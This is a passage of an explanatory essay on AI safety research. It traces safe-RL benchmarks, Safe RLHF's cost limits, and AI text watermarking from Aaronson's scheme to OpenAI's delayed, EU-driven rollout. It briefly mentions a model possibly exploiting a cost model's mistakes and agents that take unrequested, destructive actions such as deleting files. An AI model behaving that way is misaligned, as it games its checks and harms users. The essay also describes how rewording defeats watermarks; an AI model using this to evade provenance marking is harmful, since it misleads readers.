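Many academics used Safety Gym. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, called it one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning. OpenAI nevertheless stopped developing it. A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the project as an archive with no updates expected.

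A group at Peking University took over this line of work. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented a new benchmark in the same style. The documentation of another archived variant, also on Ecosyste.ms, directs users to Safety-Gymnasium for actively maintained code. The group has since released at least two updates. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), several of its members used the new benchmark to test an agent that plans using a learned model of its surroundings.

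SafeLife also led to further research. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that could guide other agents across different tasks. None of this reuse by researchers counts as adoption, because these simulated robots and game players aren't systems that people use.

### The cost limit returns in language models

Constrained reinforcement learning reappeared in work on chat models. Ordinary RLHF trains a model on a single reward, so a harmful answer can score well if it is very helpful. *Safe RLHF* (2023) has people judge answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Researchers use these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. They then train the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit, which they enforce with a Lagrange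 multiplier.

This is very close to Ray and colleagues' proposal to learn costs from human data, and the algorithm is also linked to their work. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies it as PPO with a multiplier and cites the Safety Gym paper for it.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports an early trial on Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. After training, its answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies were rated less harmful. The ratings came from a cost model, which scores harmfulness, so they would overstate the improvement if Alpaca-7B had learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes.

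The limit on the average is also a weakness here. *Safe RLHF* starts from the aim that every answer should be harmless, but limits the expected cost instead because the original aim is hard to guarantee. Suppose a cost above zero means harmful and the limit is zero. A model that gives one answer with a cost of 2 and another with a cost of −3 satisfies the limit, because the average is −0.5, even though someone still received a harmful answer.

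Several later methods try to improve on this:

- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model will probably respect the limit.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the self-adjusting multiplier with a fixed penalty, the kind of design that Ray and colleagues had argued against.
- *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the original method to models that handle images as well as text.
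- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it is writing an answer.

So researchers were still publishing new work on the idea in 2026, seven years after Safety Gym. These papers can't show whether any frontier developer trains its public models with an explicit cost limit, because a company could do so without announcing it.

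### Did the projects fail because the technology changed?

A natural explanation is that the research was sound but developers stopped building the kind of system it was for, and this fits the environments fairly well. A chatbot doesn't move objects when it answers a question, so it can't leave a box stuck in a corner. Accidents during training, which Safety Gym was built to study, also became less pressing. A robot that learns by trial and error in a real room can hurt someone, but a chatbot's bad draft generally does no harm if no user sees it.

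That explanation fits the methods less well. The cost limit survived without the simulated robots because it needs only a reward, a cost and some reinforcement learning, and RLHF already provided most of that. AUP is harder to transfer because it needs an option to do nothing and a way to estimate how well the agent could pursue other goals. In SafeLife, the researchers had to train a separate network for even one such goal.

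The methods also had problems in the environments they were designed for. Few companies would accept a robot that does a third or less of the work, and AUP's results varied a lot between four versions of one game. If more people had kept working on the algorithms, they might have fixed these problems, so the change in technology may have mattered mainly because it drew researchers away. Robotics would be a good place to check whether the methods were good enough. If companies that train robots by reinforcement learning now use cost limits, the methods were good enough and chatbot developers had less use for them. If those companies don't use cost limits either, the methods were probably too weak or too expensive.

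The change has since partly reversed. Many language models now work as agents that edit files, run programs and send messages, and they sometimes do things their users didn't ask for. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file makes the same kind of mistake as one that pushes a box into a corner. Testers could use SafeLife's measurement by copying a virtual computer, letting the agent work on one copy and comparing the two afterwards.

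That similarity is a reason to try the old measures again, but it doesn't show that developers have done so. The results would also be harder to interpret than in SafeLife, where the designers knew that any damage to a green cell was unwanted. A coding agent is supposed to change files, so someone would have to decide which changes were side effects.

Developers also have a simpler safeguard, which is to make the agent ask for approval before certain actions. Most of the agents covered by *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* do this, and it doesn't require a mathematical definition of a side effect. But people who see too many requests may stop reading them. Even a rough estimate of which actions are irreversible could help developers limit requests to those actions.

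## Why did OpenAI not release a text watermark that worked?

Most of the methods discussed so far worked poorly, cost too much or lost to something simpler. By mid-2023 OpenAI had a text watermark that worked on ordinary writing without making it worse, but didn't use it. The company began marking ChatGPT's text only in October 2026, when European law was about to require it.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, designed the watermark while on leave at OpenAI. In a November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, he said he wanted to make it harder to pass off a model's text as a person's. He had in mind students' essays, mass-produced propaganda, and forgeries of somebody's writing style. Most of the misuses he could think of required hiding the model's involvement, so a watermark would make them harder.

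Aaronson had considered two alternatives to watermarking. OpenAI could store everything its models wrote and search it on request, but the results might reveal what other people had been using the model for. Or it could train a classifier to recognise machine-made text. He said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that such classifiers were better than chance but far from reliable, and that he expected them to get worse as models learned to write more like people.

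### How the key picks a word

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software normally draws one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random draw with a calculation that uses a secret key. For each candidate *i*, the key turns the candidate and the four tokens before it into a number *r_i* between 0 and 1. The numbers look random to anyone without the key, but the same five tokens always give the same number. If *p_i* is the model's probability for the candidate, the software picks the one with the largest value of:

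*r_i*^(1/*p_i*)

A number below 1 shrinks when it is raised to a higher power, so an unlikely candidate wins only if its *r* is very close to 1. Suppose a story has reached "The cat slept on the" and the model is considering three words:

| Candidate | Model's probability *p* | Number from the key *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| floor | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| roof | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

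The software writes "roof", although it was the model's third choice. The key would give different numbers after different words, and "roof" would win exactly 20% of the time. If each *r* is treated as a random number between 0 and 1, the chance that a candidate's value falls below *x* is *x*^*p*. For "roof" to win with a value of *x*, both other candidates must fall below *x*, and the chance of that is *x*^0.5 × *x*^0.3 = *x*^0.8. The probability density of "roof" having that value is 0.2 × *x*^(−0.8). Multiplying the two gives 0.2 for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the total chance of "roof" winning is 0.2.

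Someone without the key therefore sees each word as often as they would without the watermark. A simpler kind of watermark raises the probabilities of certain words, which can make the writing worse.

### How the detector adds up the evidence

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. It recalculates *r* for every run of five tokens and adds up:

score = Σ ln(1 / (1 − *r*))

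In text without the watermark, *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each token adds 1 to the score on average. In marked text, high values of *r* are more common. "Roof" adds 2.30, while "sofa" would have added 0.92. If every choice in a marked text had the same three probabilities as this one, each token would add about 1.78 on average, and a text of 200 tokens would score about 357. An unmarked text of the same length would score about 200, with a 1% chance of exceeding 234.

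Real text usually leaves the model less choice. Aaronson's example was "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. At exactly 99%, with one alternative, a marked token adds only about 1.05 to the detection score on average, barely more than an unmarked one. A list of prime numbers leaves almost no choice, so it can hardly carry a watermark.

Aaronson proved that the number of tokens the detector needs grows in proportion to (1/δ²) · log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (how unpredictable the model's choices are) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length of text required, while reducing the chance of error from one in 100 to one in 10,000 only doubles it. OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype that got a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens.

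The watermark survives small edits because changing a word affects only the runs of five tokens that contain it. Thoroughly rewording the text removes it, as Aaronson acknowledged in the 2022 lecture.

### Ready for a year

Aaronson told an audience in Austin that he hoped OpenAI would introduce the watermark with future versions of GPT. OpenAI did not do so until October 2026.

The public learned in August 2024 how far the project had got, from a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents and unnamed insiders. According to the passage quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, OpenAI had a reliable way to detect essays written with ChatGPT. Staff had been debating it for roughly two years. It had been ready for about a year, and one insider told the Journal that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button."

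The documents also described a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one (the Journal, quoted in Willison, 2024, *4th August 2024*). But The Verge Today's *Openai chatgpt text watermark cheat detection tool* reports that some ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text, and that OpenAI was divided between acting responsibly and protecting its revenue. OpenAI had found that the watermark didn't reduce the quality of ChatGPT's writing.

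Survey answers are a poor guide to what people will do, so a user who threatens to leave may stay. But OpenAI's managers had to decide without knowing whether users would leave, and the survey gave them a reason to wait.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI responded by updating an earlier post, OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). It confirmed that it had a watermark, called it "highly accurate", and explained that it was still considering it alongside other methods. Its teams had put images and sound first because people widely considered them riskier. It gave several objections to marking text:

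- Anyone who reworded a text thoroughly could get around the watermark, and OpenAI considered this trivial for bad actors.
- Detection could stigmatise people who use AI as a writing aid, such as those whose first language isn't English.
- Even a low false positive rate would produce many false alarms if people checked a very large amount of text.

The first objection is true, but it isn't enough reason on its own to withhold a watermark. A watermark that determined propagandists can avoid may still catch a student who pastes in an answer unchanged. The watermark that OpenAI eventually released has the same weakness.

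The second is more serious than it may look. If a foreign student wrote an essay and then asked ChatGPT to correct it, the detector would rightly detect ChatGPT, and a teacher might treat this as cheating. The detector isn't more likely to mistake a foreign student's own writing for a machine's, since the score depends on the key and not on style. Improving its accuracy therefore wouldn't help, and OpenAI could only limit who has the detector or persuade people not to read too much into the result.

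The number of false alarms depends on how widely people use the detector. With a false positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 50,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 500. By Aaronson's formula, a stricter threshold causes fairly little loss of detection in longer texts, so the objection about false alarms is strongest for short ones.

*Megfelelhetne az OpenAI az uniós szabványoknak, de a vállalat retteg*, a Hungarian article from Economx the same month, put losing customers first among OpenAI's reasons, citing the news site Euractiv. OpenAI's own list didn't include this reason. The article also noted that the EU's new AI Act would require OpenAI to mark its text from August 2026 anyway.

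In Leike's terms, the watermark had almost no alignment tax, because it left the model as capable as before. But it would mainly benefit teachers, editors and readers, most of whom don't pay OpenAI for the service, and it would expose OpenAI's own customers, who could switch to a competitor that didn't mark its text. This gives a company a reason to hold back even if most of its staff think everyone would be better off with watermarks.

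### Why did Google go ahead?

Google DeepMind built its own text watermark, SynthID-Text, and put it into Gemini. Its method, tournament sampling, compares candidate words in rounds and uses numbers from a secret key to pick the winners. Google's researchers described it in *Nature* in October 2024, with evidence from nearly 20 million Gemini responses. Google has released the code, so other developers can add the watermark to their own models.

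Google was already watermarking text in a major product while OpenAI was still weighing the risks. Technical differences don't explain this, because both watermarks change how the software picks the next word from the model's candidates, and both need enough text and enough plausible words to choose from to be detectable.

Commercial differences are a more likely explanation, though there is no public account of Google's reasoning to confirm it. ChatGPT was OpenAI's main product, and students were an obvious group of users. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it had less to lose if some people avoided Gemini. The detector matters as much as the watermark, because users have little to fear from a hidden pattern that nobody around them can check for. The Journal had presented OpenAI's tool as a way for teachers to catch students who cheated.

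OpenAI wasn't opposed to watermarks in general, but text came last, after images and audio. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that the company would add Google's SynthID to its images, and the company extended this to audio in July.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to make its output identifiable by machine. As amended in 2026, the Act has applied this duty to new systems since 2 August. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* gives 2 December as the deadline for providers already on the market.

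The law allows methods other than watermarks. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) assesses five approaches, including metadata, logs of a model's output and classifiers that recognise machine-made text. In 2024 OpenAI was interested in metadata because a cryptographic signature produces no false positives. But people mostly copy a chatbot's text and paste it elsewhere, which leaves the file's metadata behind but keeps a watermark.

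The Commission also published a code of practice in June 2026, which WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes as voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to it by August, according to Information Age.

Anthropic acted first. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, every Claude model launched since 2 August marks its text worldwide. By November the company had also added the watermark to many older models. Only approved organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions, can use its detector.

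OpenAI then announced on 5 October that it was extending its work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". It had developed a new watermark, textGrain, which it would introduce for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex over the following weeks. On 6 November the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) described the rollout as still in progress.

### How much of Aaronson's scheme survived?

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) compares the new watermark with Aaronson's. In Aaronson's watermark, the key determines every choice, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer each time, which is annoying for someone who asks for another version. He had already suggested to Filan that mixing some true randomness back in would fix this, though it would weaken the signal.

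textGrain makes a similar compromise. The key sorts the possible words into groups and gives the groups random-looking numbers. The software favours groups with high numbers, but an "entropy budget" limits how far the key can influence the choice, and the rest stays random. The detector then adds up −ln(1 − *Y*), where *Y* is the number for the chosen word's group, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is the same formula as Aaronson's score.

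Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee worked out when a detector can still find each watermark in very long, heavily edited texts. Suppose that in a text of *n* tokens, a share *n*^(−*a*) still carries the watermark, and the model's most likely next token typically has probability 1 − *n*^(−*b*). A detector can find Aaronson's watermark if *a* + *b*/2 is less than 1/2. For textGrain in its default form, *a* + *b* must be less than 1/2, which is stricter.

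In a text of 10,000 tokens where the most likely word has a probability of about 84%, *b* is 0.2. Aaronson's watermark would then need to survive in about 2.5% of the tokens, and textGrain in about 6%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because the formulas hold only as texts become infinitely long. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to the key supplying only a fixed number of sets of random-looking numbers for each choice of word, not to the randomness that textGrain preserves. They also construct a simple scheme that preserves just as much randomness and stays detectable in a case where textGrain doesn't.

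In OpenAI's own tests, a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts caught about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those of 400 tokens, according to Antena 3's *Textele scrise cu ChatGPT vor avea un watermark invizibil*. Those passages were on subjects such as psychology, and detection was much worse in mathematics. In another test, light editing cut the detection rate from about 92% to 66%, and heavier editing cut it to 17%.

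### Was it the law?

The 2026 watermark doesn't resolve the objections OpenAI raised in 2024. Rewording the text still defeats it, and it still can't show whether ChatGPT wrote an essay or only corrected it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) makes the same point about press releases that people write themselves and then tidy up with Claude. If these problems had been the real obstacle, they should have stopped OpenAI in 2026 too.

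The best evidence that the law changed OpenAI's decision is that the watermark is on by default only in the EU. The Indian Express' *OpenAI is adding watermarks to ChatGPT text in the EU* reports this default for ChatGPT's text. Developers elsewhere can switch the watermark on for some of OpenAI's models, but it is off unless they do. OpenAI attributes its caution partly to the limits of the technology, but those limits are the same outside the EU, and the main difference is the legal duty.

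The law probably helped by making it illegal for OpenAI to keep waiting in Europe and by putting the same duty on competitors, which gave customers there less reason to leave. A company's own commitment, such as the one behind Anthropic's classifiers, can also keep it from delaying, but doesn't bind its competitors.

It also had effects outside Europe. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* reports that one leading provider marks text worldwide because it can't yet limit the feature by region. The description fits Anthropic. A company that has to build a watermark for one market may find it easier to leave it on everywhere than to restrict it.

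Not every company needed a legal requirement, since Google watermarked Gemini's text about two years before the duty applied. The Act was already on its way when Google published its method, so the prospect of a duty may have influenced Google, but OpenAI faced the same prospect and waited.

The law has so far achieved only part of what Aaronson wanted, which was for people to be able to tell when a model had written something. They need a detector to do that, and OpenAI initially limits access to its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations. This protects foreign students from suspicious teachers and keeps OpenAI from losing those students as customers, but most teachers and editors still can't check whether ChatGPT wrote a text.
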